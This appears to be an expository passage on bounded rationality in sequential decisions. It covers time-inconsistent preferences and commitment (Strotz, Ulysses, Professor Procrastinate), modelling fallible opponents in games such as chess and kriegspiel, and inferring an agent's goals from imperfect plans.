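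Under the static assumption, the second move is worth 0.5 without the check, so the player's best move is the safe one, worth 0.6. The check has a static value of 0.2. Under the dynamic assumption, the player will learn both outcomes before the later choice, so the second move is already worth 0.75 and the check adds only 0.05. If running the check reduces the player's payoff by 0.1, a player using the static value will run it before moving, while one using the dynamic value will move first and think later.

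A bounded player will usually be between these extremes. If it will learn both outcomes before the later choice with probability *r*, and otherwise learns nothing more, the second move is worth 0.5 + 0.25*r* without the check. If checking now takes 0.1 off the payoff, it is worthwhile when *r* is below 0.8. Both of Sezener's values assume that the player will choose whichever position looks best at the later choice. A player that will be rushed at that point may misjudge the positions, which gives it another reason to check now.

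### Frank's attempt with Spider solitaire

In the 1994 thesis, Frank tried to extend these methods from two-player games to single-agent decision analysis, mainly for large medical decision trees. A program would search only part of the tree, estimate the values of the leaves at the edge of that part, and use the methods of Russell and Wefald or Baum and Smith to decide where to search further.

Frank chose Spider, a solitaire card game played with two packs, as a test case. Some cards are face down, so the game has chance nodes, but a player can rearrange the visible cards in many ways before revealing new ones. Careful play therefore makes a large difference. Frank planned to measure the scores and running time of a program that chose its computations in this way, and to compare it with random and simpler players.

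The difficulty was the number of chance branches. A turned-over card can be any of up to 52 kinds, and each could affect the value of the position. Three such moves can produce about 140,000 combinations, so a partial search would not get far. Much of the search would also be pointless, because a player often exposes a card while moving others and does not need to know what it is for the next few moves.

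Frank considered separating the move that uncovers a card from looking at the card, so that the program could search further before branching. This would shorten the analysis, but a real player would see the card at once and could choose the next moves based on it. Other positions called for different simplifications. Sometimes it matters only whether the new card is a king, which reduces 52 branches to two. Two piles may be interchangeable, or a group of positions may be equivalent because the player can move freely back and forth between them.

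Frank could have written special code for each case but thought a program should handle them all by one general method. The search-control techniques could not do this because they work on a tree of fully specified positions. Frank therefore stopped before implementing the program or running the experiments, and turned to methods for reasoning about groups of positions. *Rational abstract search* describes work on such methods, again with Spider as the example. Frank left open whether a more intensive effort could adapt the game techniques. The study provides no evidence on how well a single agent follows through on its computations, because Frank stopped at an earlier problem, building a tree the agent could usefully search.

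## What to do now if you expect to choose badly later

Most methods for choosing computations assume that the agent will take whichever external action looks best after deliberation. An agent that expects to do worse than this has to decide at the first node how to deal with its later bad choice. Economists and philosophers have studied this decision mainly in people who know which option is better and still don't take it. Some of their answers also apply to an agent that runs out of time or miscalculates.

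### Why people abandon their plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who plans how to spend a fixed sum over time will keep to the plan if nothing unexpected happens. People in his model give a pleasure less weight the further away it is. Suppose a pleasure counts in full today, at 50% of its value if it is a day away, and at 45% if it is two days away. Someone can have a treat worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after. Today the treats count as 5 and 6.75, so the person plans to wait. Tomorrow they will count as 10 and 7.5, so the person will take the smaller treat.

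Strotz proved that people who weight pleasures by how far off they are will reliably keep to their plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate. Suppose each extra day cuts the weight by a fifth, and a person can have a treat worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after. The larger treat is worth more both today (9.6 against 8) and tomorrow (12 against 10), so the person keeps to a plan to wait for it.

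A person who doesn't notice the problem, whom Strotz calls a spendthrift, keeps making plans and dropping them. A person who does notice it may precommit by removing the later options that would break the plan or by attaching a penalty to them. If they can't precommit, they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

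In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a choice he faces before he sets out. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and decide, once he hears the song, whether to sail on or stay on the island for ever. This tree has the same shape as the small tree with a safe and a risky act. Suppose that, before he sets out, he values being tied to the mast at 6, sailing on unbound at 10 and staying at 0. After he hears the song, he will prefer to stay.

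A naive agent assumes it can follow any path through the decision tree, so it starts down the path with the best ending. A sophisticated agent, following Strotz's consistent planning, first works out what it will choose at the later node and takes that as given. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it.

| Agent | Choice at the first node | Choice at the later node | Result |
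|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Risky act | The option worth 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Safe act | None | 6 |
| Resolute, if able to keep to its plan | Risky act | The option worth 10 | 10 |

A naive agent uses expecti-max with its present preferences at every node. A sophisticated agent uses the probabilities of its later choices, so it takes the risky act if its probability of follow-through, *p*, is above 0.6. Naivety can be a matter of degree. Le Yaouanq defines sophisticated people as those with exactly the right model of their future choices, and naive people as those who underestimate how often they will deviate.

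An agent may also leave the later choice out of its tree entirely. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) describes earlier sailors in the story of the Sirens who saw only two options, a short route past the island and a long detour. They did not know they would face a later choice, so a better estimate of *p* would not have helped them.

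Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), for agents whose preferences about risk violate expected utility theory. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 tickets, 66 of which pay nothing. If they draw one of the other 34, they can take $2,400 or gamble on $2,500, which they win unless they hold ticket number 1. Before the draw, many people would plan to gamble, because a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 looks better than a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Once they have drawn one of the 34 tickets, the same people may prefer the certain $2,400. A sophisticated agent expects to switch, while a resolute agent gambles as planned.

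The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what it would mean for a free agent to choose against its preferences. If the agent cares about keeping its resolutions, the analyst should include that in the utilities, and the agent will then keep to the plan because it prefers to. If the resolution leaves it no choice, the later node is not a decision node. Resolute choice would not change the advice to Ulysses either, because the song will alter what he wants.

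Experiments differ on which type of person is most common. Hey and Panaccione had people allocate money in two stages, with a chance event in between. They classified most people as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and few as naive. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito used people's valuations of decision problems as well as their choices, and found slightly more naive people than resolute ones and very few sophisticated ones. Allocating money involves much less temptation than the Sirens' song, so someone who is resolute in the laboratory may still break a diet.

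### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers discuss the same problem as one about duty. Holly Smith published their standard case in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) made it famous. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. The outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes the review, and 0 if he accepts but doesn't write it. If he declines, someone else will write a weaker review, worth 5. He can write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never do it.

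Actualists hold that the value of an act depends on what the agent would go on to do. Procrastinate would not write the review, so accepting is worth 0 and he should decline. Possibilists hold that an agent should do whatever belongs to the best course of action it could follow over the rest of its life. Like expecti-max, they value accepting at 10, and they say he should accept. A sophisticated agent in his place would accept if its probability of writing the review were above 0.5.

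According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), perhaps the main objection to possibilism is that acting on it may lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts, as possibilists say he should, no review gets written. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write.

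Critics add that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not say "turn right". This defends possibilism as an account of duty, but Procrastinate still needs the friend's advice when deciding how to answer the invitation.

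One objection to actualism is that it excuses people's faults. Procrastinate escapes a duty because he is unreliable, while a more conscientious colleague would have to accept. In a more extreme case, a murderer could kill nobody, but he will freely kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Under simple forms of actualism, he ought to kill one person today. Actualists reply that ignoring what people would really do does too much harm, in this case ten deaths instead of one.

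Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism gives two answers. If the options are to accept or decline, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write. He cannot do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their explanation of how he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have no duty to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), from the same blog, quotes them distinguishing how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Procrastinate, however, still has to accept or decline the invitation.

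Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Apathetic Andy can play video games tonight or read the philosopher Peter Singer's work, and tomorrow he can give his spare money to charity. He will give the money only if he reads Singer tonight. Possibilists have to permit the video games, because Andy could play them and still give the money. Actualists require him to read. Expecti-max shares this fault, because it assigns no value to an act whose only benefit is to make a good later choice more likely.

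### Securitism and hybrid views

Securitists hold that Procrastinate's duty depends on what he can settle now. In Douglas Portmore's version, a course of action is a relevant option only if the agent would carry it out after forming some intention that they can form now without needing unreasonable beliefs or desires. If Procrastinate is about to accept with no intention of writing the review, but would write it if he sincerely decided to today, he should accept and make that decision. If he would put the review off whatever he decided today, he should decline.

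Critics object that an agent with a bad enough character still escapes its duties under securitism, Portmore's view. Jacob Ross raises a different problem. Suppose that nothing a woman can intend today would ensure that she kills nobody five years from now. The best she can secure today is killing one person instead of two. When the day comes, however, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's view, her best course today includes a killing that will be wrong when she commits it. Ross instead requires her to do the best she can at each moment, treating as fixed only what is not up to her at that moment.

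Some hybrid views rank an agent's duties. On Michael McKinsey's view, Procrastinate's primary duty is to accept and write, and his secondary duty is to decline. He fails only in the primary duty if he declines, but in both if he accepts and doesn't write. So a friend can advise him to decline and still blame him for being unreliable.

To value the first act, an agent needs the probability that it will follow through after forming the best intention it can now. It can ignore the question of blame. This approach is close to securitism, but it uses a probability where securitism uses a fixed fact about what the agent would do. Some philosophers think free choice requires an open future, and *Probabilism* proposes a way to resolve the debate that is compatible with this requirement.

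### Predicting an act while deciding on it

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. Philosophers summarise the claim as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If the claim also applied to later acts, sophisticated choice would be impossible.

Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* critically examines one of their arguments, which uses the idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would bet on it. Suppose an agent can do A, worth 6, or B, worth 5. For a price of 1, it can buy a bet that pays 3 if it does B. It should buy the bet and do B, for a total of 7. If the bet instead costs 0.1 and pays 0.3, the odds are the same, but the agent should refuse it and do A, because betting and doing B would total only 5.2. The agent's willingness to bet therefore depends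 on how much it would gain, and is no evidence of how likely it thought B was.

Spohn and Levi also argued that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options are useless, because the agent compares A and B by their utilities, and the probability that it will do A makes neither act better. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* also defends a weaker thesis, that an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility while it deliberates.

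These arguments do not apply to a later act that the agent cannot settle now. At the first node of the small tree, the agent is choosing between the safe and the risky act, and which is better depends on *p*, the probability that it will later take the 10. The agent can also bet on its later choice. If only a miscalculation could make it miss the 10, a bet that pays 0.1 if it takes the 10 is unlikely to affect how well it calculates. An agent that would pay up to 0.07 for this bet puts *p* at 0.7. Levi's weaker condition also holds, since the agent regards both later options as possible.

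The arguments do apply if the agent can decide now what it will do later. A Procrastinate who would write the review if he decided to today is already deliberating about writing it. He should make that decision instead of assuming from his past delays that he won't write it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is currently choosing between. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for the thesis that it cannot, and suggests several uses for such probabilities. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies that the relation between deliberation and prediction is complicated. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis but attribute some of the apparent disagreement to terminology. A sophisticated agent does not need to resolve this dispute if its later act is not yet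 under its control.

### Forecasts that change the choice

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) considers whether free choice limits prediction even when the predictor knows everything about the agent and the agent does not choose at random. Prediction might be difficult, for example, if the agent learns the forecast and reacts to it.

Suppose Procrastinate will keep a week free for the review if he thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to write it, and will then write it with probability 0.9. Otherwise he will fill the week with other work and write the review with probability 0.2. Either forecast, 0.9 or 0.2, is accurate if he believes it. Accepting is worth 9 under the higher forecast, so he should accept, but only 2 under the lower one, so he should decline. He can't learn from his record which forecast to adopt, but he can avoid the problem by adding to his tree the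 option of committing now to keep the week free. Accepting and keeping the week free is worth 9 minus the value of the other work, so he should do this if the other work is worth less than 4.

Making a forecast can also make it false. Suppose an agent stops checking its work if it forecasts a chance of success of 0.6 or more, and then succeeds with probability 0.4. If its forecast is lower, it checks everything and succeeds with probability 0.9. No forecast is accurate in this case. But if the agent's care changes gradually with its forecast *q*, so that its probability of success is *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*q*, a forecast of 0.6 is accurate.

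Overconfidence can help. Suppose that Procrastinate's confidence makes him work harder, so that *p* = 0.3 + 0.3*q*. The only accurate forecast is about 0.43, and if he makes it he should decline and get 5. If he wrongly feels certain that he will write the review, he will accept, and *p* will be 0.6. He expects 10 and gets 6 on average, which is still better than 5. But he would find it hard to adopt this belief on purpose if he knew it was false.

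### Commitment against temptation

Strotz saw many ordinary arrangements as forms of commitment. People joined Christmas Clubs and bought savings-type insurance policies despite low returns. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Schelling (1980) likewise describes Christmas saving as a sophisticated arrangement that banks offer to people who are poor at saving.

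Without a commitment, the agent in the small tree would choose the better of the safe act, worth 6, and the risky act, worth 10*p*. A commitment that guarantees the 10 is therefore worth 10 minus the larger of these values. An agent with *p* = 0.5 should give up as much as 4 for it, and one with *p* = 0.9 as much as 1. A naive agent will give up nothing because it expects to take the 10 anyway.

A penalty on the bad option can be as effective as removing it. Suppose that at the later node, the agent will be tempted to value the bad option at 12 and the good one at 10. A penalty of 3 lowers the bad option to 9, so the agent will choose the good one and never incur the penalty. A bet on one's own good behaviour, like those discussed above, also becomes a commitment once it is large enough to change the later choice.

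The agent also has to think of the remedy in time. In Hammond's account, the sorceress Circe suggests that Ulysses block his crew's ears with wax and have them tie him to the mast with his own ears open. The wax protects the crew from temptation, and the rope lets Ulysses hear the song without acting on it. He can arrange both after turning towards the island, but only before the ship comes within earshot. The earlier sailors' decision tree included neither remedy.

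Strotz thought that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities kept people from committing themselves more often. They will even pay to keep options open. He also doubted that anyone could say which preferences should count when a person's earlier and later ones conflict, and compared a person over time to an infinity of individuals. Ulysses, for example, wants to be tied up before the Sirens sing, but wants his crew to untie him once they start.

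### When the agent cannot find the better option

A chess player who miscalculates has no such conflict, because the player wants to win both before and after the mistake. The arithmetic of sophisticated choice is the same whether the agent would miss the 10 through temptation or miscalculation. But remedies that work by changing what the agent wants may fail to prevent miscalculation. Suppose an agent that is already trying its best has probability *p* = 0.7 of choosing the 10, and someone adds a penalty of 5 to the option worth 0. If the penalty does not improve the agent's calculation, the value of the risky act falls from 7 to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, and the agent should now take the safe act.

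A player can resolve to check every capture before moving, but not to find the winning move. Removing bad options in advance works only if the player already knows which options are bad. Commitment also prevents the player from using what it learns later. In the earlier game with two 0.5 positions, committing to one now is better than waiting to see both outcomes only if the player would then choose worse than at random. Temptation can easily make a person choose that badly, but miscalculation usually won't.

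Hammond's procedure for bounded agents lets them revise their plans. After each decision, the agent discards the branches it can no longer reach and uses the time this saves to add detail to the rest of the tree before choosing again. An agent that changes its plan because of the added detail is not weak-willed.

The objection that actualism excuses people's faults also has less force here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bad character is only one reason an agent may fail to carry out a good plan. Others are ignorance, clumsiness and an inability to understand a later act. Few people would blame a beginner for avoiding a position that only a grandmaster could win. Possibilists must decide what the beginner "can" do. If that includes every legal move, they must recommend any position with a hidden win, however unlikely the beginner is to find it.

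A simpler plan often helps a limited agent. Suppose the agent gets each step of a plan right with probability 0.9, and any mistake leaves it with 0. A four-step plan worth 10 then has an expected value of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, while a one-step plan worth 8 has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Expecti-max would favour the four-step plan because it compares 10 with 8, ignoring the chance of mistakes.

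The agent can also improve the later choice by practising, leaving more time, or working out the answer now. In the small tree, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 gains nothing, because the safe act is still at least as good. Raising it to 0.8 makes the risky act worth 8, which is 2 more than the safe act, so that improvement is worth 2 to the agent. An agent that can make only a small improvement should therefore skip it and take the safe act, unless it expects to face the same kind of choice again.

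## Modelling another agent's imperfect choices

Anyone modelling Professor Procrastinate will go wrong if they assume that he carries out the best plan open to him. An adviser who has to predict whether he will write the review will wrongly predict that he will. An observer may instead want to know what he was trying to achieve, and after seeing him accept and then write nothing, will wrongly conclude that he never wanted to write it.

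### Searching against a fallible opponent

Minimax assumes that the opponent will always find the reply that is worst for the player. Against a weak opponent, this can lead the player to reject the better move. Suppose one move is worth 5 to the player whatever the opponent does, and another allows three replies, worth 4, 9 and 9. Minimax values the second move at 4 and selects the first. But if the opponent misses the reply worth 4 more than one time in five, the second move is better on average.

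Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, replaced the minimum at the opponent's nodes with a weighted average. Donkers, in a thesis on search with opponent models, gives their formula. The program ranks the replies from best to worst for the opponent, and the reply with rank *r* has the probability

P(*r*) = *s* × (1 − *s*)^(*r* − 1), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the replies.

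Here *s* is the opponent's playing strength. At *s* = 1 the opponent always finds the best reply, which gives minimax, and as *s* approaches 0 its choice becomes random. With three replies and *s* = 0.5, the opponent picks the best, second-best and worst replies with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the second move is worth 4/7 × 4 + 3/7 × 9, or about 6.1. The player should choose it whenever *s* is below about 0.79. The program still takes the maximum at its own nodes, so it doesn't allow for its own mistakes.

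Abramson's 1986 survey, *Control Strategies for Two Player Games*, reports that Reibman and Ballard's method did better on artificial game trees than minimax with one extra move of search. Reibman and Ballard claimed this only for particular situations, but found the gain against both perfect and imperfect opponents. A perfect opponent makes no mistakes to exploit, so some of the gain must have another source. The averaging itself may be one, because it makes the program less dependent on any single leaf estimate, as it does under the product rule.

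Ballard then compared several alternatives to minimax. Loveland (1983), in *Search Algorithms and Their Implementation*, reports that all of them did slightly but significantly better than minimax, and that rules based on averages did better than rules based on products. Improvement was most likely when minimax rated several moves as equal. In that case, the program loses nothing, by its own estimates, if it picks the move that gives the opponent more ways to make a mistake.

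Donkers makes two objections to Reibman and Ballard's formula. The first is that it uses only the rank of a reply and one overall measure of the opponent's strength, so it takes no account of how hard the position is. Under the formula, an opponent of a given strength is as likely to miss an obvious recapture as a deep defensive idea. The second is that the probability of a mistake doesn't depend on how much it would lose, whereas in logit choice it does.

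The other objection is that the program ranks the opponent's replies by values that already include the opponent's later mistakes. Suppose one reply would win for the opponent, but only if it then found a very difficult move. The program may rank this reply low and predict that the opponent will avoid it, but a real opponent may not foresee that it would miss the difficult move. In the terms used for people who abandon their plans, the formula assumes a sophisticated opponent, while many real ones are naive. Donkers knew of no practical game program that used the method.

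### The price of a wrong model

A player who knows exactly how an opponent errs can sometimes win a lost game. In Donkers's example, two players start with five matches and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player wins by taking one, because four matches are left and every reply loses. Under minimax, the second player's replies are therefore all equally bad. But if the second player knows that the first never takes three matches, the second should take one, leaving three. The first player then has to leave one or two, and the second takes them and wins.

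Such knowledge is rarely so exact. In the example with replies worth 4, 9 and 9, suppose the player thinks the opponent will miss the best reply three times in ten, but it misses only one time in ten. The player expects 5.5 from the second move but gets 4.5 on average, which is 0.5 less than the safe move gives. The loss grows with the stakes. If the best reply were worth −10 instead of 4, the opponent would have to miss it about 79 per cent of the time to justify the risk.

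Donkers describes a similar analysis by Jansen, in which a player knows the game perfectly but has a partly wrong model of the opponent. Gambling on the opponent's mistakes is worthwhile only if the player predicts them fairly accurately and the opponent makes a moderate number of them. If there are too few, the gamble seldom succeeds, and if there are too many, sound play will presumably win anyway.

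Jansen also designed a method that takes no such risk, for chess endings in which a computer with a complete table of the correct moves is losing to a person who may make mistakes. The program considers only the moves that are best against perfect play and picks the one that leaves the person the smallest share of correct replies. If one move leaves 15 correct replies out of 20 and another leaves one out of 20, it chooses the second. A perfect opponent would win just as quickly either way. In *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search*, Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues likewise identify a class of risk-free methods for using a model of a fallible opponent, along with strategies that balance possible gains against possible losses.

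The damage from a wrong opponent model also depends on how the program plans. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) compared two planners in a simple real-time strategy game. One, which evolves whole sequences of its own actions, was much more sensitive to errors in its opponent model than the other, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree from simulated play. When the opponent was unknown and computing time was short, the evolutionary planner did better with no explicit opponent model, while the tree search did better when it worked out the opponent's actions within its own tree.

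In a game between two players with opposed interests, minimax guarantees a player the value it computes against any opponent, provided the search reaches the end of the game. There is no equally simple safeguard with three or more players, because a player who can no longer win may still decide which of the others does. In *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Sturtevant and Bowling found that a program needs opponent modelling to play such games well against unknown opponents.

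### Paranoid and overconfident players

An opponent may also choose badly because it cannot see the whole position. In *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2010) compared two simple opponent models for games in which players hide some or all of their moves from each other. A paranoid player assumes that the opponent will always make the move that is worst for the paranoid player, while an overconfident player assumes that the opponent moves at random.

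The paranoid player also assumes the worst about what has already happened. It values a move by its worst result in any position consistent with what it has seen, while the overconfident player averages over those positions. If one move wins in 999 of 1,000 possible positions and loses in the other, and a second move draws in all of them, the paranoid player takes the draw.

Either model can do worse than the other, depending on the game. In one small game, the second player can force a draw or let the first player choose between winning and losing. An overconfident second player assumes the first will choose at random, so it values both options at 0 and tosses a coin, which lets the opponent win half the time. In another game, both of the second player's options could lose, so a paranoid player rates them as equally bad and picks at random, even though one is better on average.

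When nothing is hidden, the choice of model may not matter. Parker and colleagues proved that if a game can end only in a win or a loss, and both players search to the end, the overconfident player's moves are as good as minimax's. From a forced win, every reply leads to another forced win, so the average over random replies is still a certain win. From any other position, at least one reply avoids a forced win, so the average is lower. The overconfident player therefore always takes a forced win. The proof fails if draws are possible, because this player may turn down a certain draw for a position that a random opponent would usually lose and a good one would win.

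To compare the models when moves are hidden, Parker and colleagues used P-games, N-games and a simplified form of Kalah. Each game lasted ten moves, with two, three or four options per move, and both programs searched to the end of the game. The researchers hid between none and all of each player's moves, in steps of a fifth. They ran 2,000 P-games for each setting. In P-games and N-games, the two models did equally well when no moves were hidden, and the overconfident player did better when any were. In Kalah, which allows draws, the paranoid player was slightly ahead when no moves were hidden, and also when there were two options and a fifth or two-fifths of the moves were hidden. The overconfident player did better in the other settings.

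They then tried kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces and a referee announces captures and illegal moves. Each program had 30 seconds a move and searched one, two or three moves deep. The overconfident player came out ahead in all nine pairings of depths. Its average score over 500 games ranged from 0.084 to 0.278, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

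These contests favoured the overconfident player more than they appear to. In kriegspiel, nearly every set of possible positions includes a lost one, so a paranoid player rates all its moves as lost and picks among them at random. The overconfident player assumed that its opponent moved at random, which was nearly true here. A fairer test is against a third program, the researchers' own earlier kriegspiel player.

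| Search depth | Possible game histories sampled per move | Paranoid player's average score | Overconfident player's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,683 | −0.066 | +0.194 |
| 2 | 321 | +0.032 | +0.122 |
| 3 | 67 | +0.024 | +0.012 |

The overconfident player did clearly better at the first two depths. There was no clear difference at the third, perhaps because neither program had time to sample enough histories.

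A random model can work well even when the opponent is trying hard. Suppose the opponent has ten moves, and each is the best one in a tenth of the positions that the player considers possible. An opponent that always finds its best move will still look random to the player, who doesn't know which position is the real one. Parker and colleagues also proved that a search using the opponent's true choice probabilities plays optimally against that opponent. Paranoia and overconfidence are guesses about how the opponent will choose, for a player who doesn't have those probabilities.

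### Models fitted to human play

A modeller with enough records of a player's choices can instead estimate the probabilities, for example by fitting a formula to them. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes a chess model that calculates the probability of each available move from the moves' values and a few parameters for the player's skill. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (Haworth, 2003) defines imaginary players for chess endings, ranging from one that always picks the best move to one that always picks the worst. A program can use these as practice partners of suitable skill, or rate a real player by finding which imaginary player plays most similarly.

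Maia, a family of chess programs, uses a neural network instead of a formula. Its designers trained each version to imitate players in one narrow rating band, using roughly 10 million games per band. Maia predicts the human move from the position without searching ahead.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, that the version of Maia trained on the weakest players seems to be stronger than they are. Individual players make their own mistakes, and a model that always picks the most popular move avoids most of them. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games. Stronger players plan more, and a program that does not search has trouble imitating plans. A model can therefore predict single moves well and still be wrong about who will win.

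The researchers combined imitation with search. Their program searches for good moves but is penalized for departing from the human model. Their version for the board game Diplomacy uses Ortega and Braun's formula for limited deliberation, but replaces the agent's prior probabilities with the human model's, and 1/λ with a number *k* that sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 80 per cent of the time and an unusual one 20 per cent, and search shows that the unusual move is better by 1. The program plays the unusual move about 40 per cent of the time with *k* = 1 and about 65 per cent with *k* = 0.5.

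For chess and Go, they used a tree search that was similarly biased towards the human model. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human's move.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
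| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search improves predictions of human chess moves, most of all for the strongest players, but search with too weak a pull toward the imitation model predicts worse than no search at all. A modeller who assumes that people follow the best computed line makes this error. Search improves accuracy only slightly but makes play much stronger. At some settings the program beat the imitation model in more than 90 per cent of games and still predicted human moves better. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues report that their method matched the accuracy of imitation and played much better.

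People also think longer in some positions than in others. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a chess program called Allie to predict how long a person would think as well as which move they would make. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would take longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average. The same program without search, or with a fixed amount of it, matched them much less closely.

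### What a failed plan says about an aim

To infer an agent's goal, a modeller has to reason backwards from its choices. Suppose a gem lies behind two locked doors, with a comfortable room between them. The agent has one key, and a second key lies some distance in the other direction. The agent walks straight to the first door, unlocks it with its only key, enters the room and finds that it cannot open the second door. It may have wanted the gem and planned badly, or simply wanted the room.

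Bayes' rule says how the modeller should update. The odds in favour of the gem after seeing the behaviour are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(behaviour | wants the gem) / P(behaviour | wants the room).

Suppose the modeller begins 90 per cent confident that the agent wants the gem, which is odds of 9 to 1. An agent that wants the room would certainly behave like this, but a perfect planner that wants the gem never would, because it would fetch the second key first. The new odds are 9 × 0 = 0, so the modeller becomes certain that the agent does not want the gem.

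If the modeller thinks an agent wanting the gem would look only as far as the first door 40 per cent of the time, the new odds are 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to 1, so the modeller is still 78 per cent confident that the agent wants the gem. The failed plan is evidence against that aim in both cases, but much weaker evidence in the second.

Keeping the perfect planner and adding a small chance of a slip at each step hardly helps. Suppose the walk to the first door takes ten steps, all of them away from the second key, and the agent steps the wrong way one time in ten. Ten independent slips in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, whereas a single short-sighted plan explains all ten steps. Treating mistakes as random noise in each choice therefore suits an agent that occasionally slips much better than one that competently carries out a bad plan.

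### Agents that plan a little and then replan

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a model of such agents in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The modelled agent searches for a plan up to a limit that varies at random, favouring actions that seem to lead towards its goal. If it reaches the limit without finding a complete plan, it heads for the most promising position it has found. When its plan runs out, it searches again from where it is.

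The modeller's program keeps many guesses at once, each pairing a possible goal with a plan for reaching it. When the agent acts, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and less to the others. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent has reached the end of that plan, so it does not have to solve the whole problem for every goal after every step.

The tests included puzzles with doors, keys and gems. In one, the agent used its key to get closer to a gem without realising that it would need more keys, and never reached it. The program still inferred the right gem. Across several kinds of puzzle, it inferred goals more accurately than standard methods that assume near-perfect planning with random noise in each action, including on paths with failures and backtracking.

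Replanning also gives the modeller more evidence. In the example with the room, suppose an agent that wants the gem goes back for the second key 90 per cent of the time, and one that wants the room goes back 5 per cent of the time. If the agent goes back, the odds in favour of the gem rise from 3.6:1 to about 65:1. If it sits down, they fall to about 0.4:1. A modeller who became certain of the agent's goal after the first mistake could not learn from either event.

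Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly wanted to find the agent's goal. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, also estimate how much each agent computes. They suppose that an agent runs a procedure that improves its answer step by step, and that it stops after a number of steps the modeller cannot see. This number is the agent's budget. The probability of an action *a*, given a goal *g*, is

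P(*a* | *g*) = the sum over budgets *b* of P(*b*) × P(*a* | *g*, *b*).

The modeller infers the agent's budgets and goals together from its behaviour. Suppose a short search favours one move in certain chess positions and a long search favours another. If a player picks the move favoured by the long search in seven of ten such positions, the modeller can assign a probability of about 0.7 to the larger budget. Choices in positions where both searches agree don't help the modeller estimate the budget.

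Jacob, Gupta and Andreas tested this on three tasks: inferring a traveller's destination from part of a route, inferring what a speaker means from their words, and predicting human chess moves. Their model matched or outperformed logit choice, and the estimated budgets correlated with measures such as a chess player's skill. A logit precision can measure skill too, but it treats two mistakes of the same size alike, even if a moment's thought would prevent one and only a long analysis would prevent the other.

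### Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from errors

Both methods assume in advance how the agent plans. In general, a modeller cannot drop this assumption and learn the agent's aims and errors together from its behaviour alone, however much of it they observe.

A modeller who can freely choose an agent's beliefs and values can make any behaviour look rational. Frank calls an account of an agent a rational interpretation if it ascribes beliefs and values that make every choice look rational. For example, a chess player who loses their queen may have wanted to lose it, or may have believed that the move would win. Calling the player rational in this sense rules nothing out. It also gives little help in predicting the next move, because the modeller chose the values to fit the moves already made.

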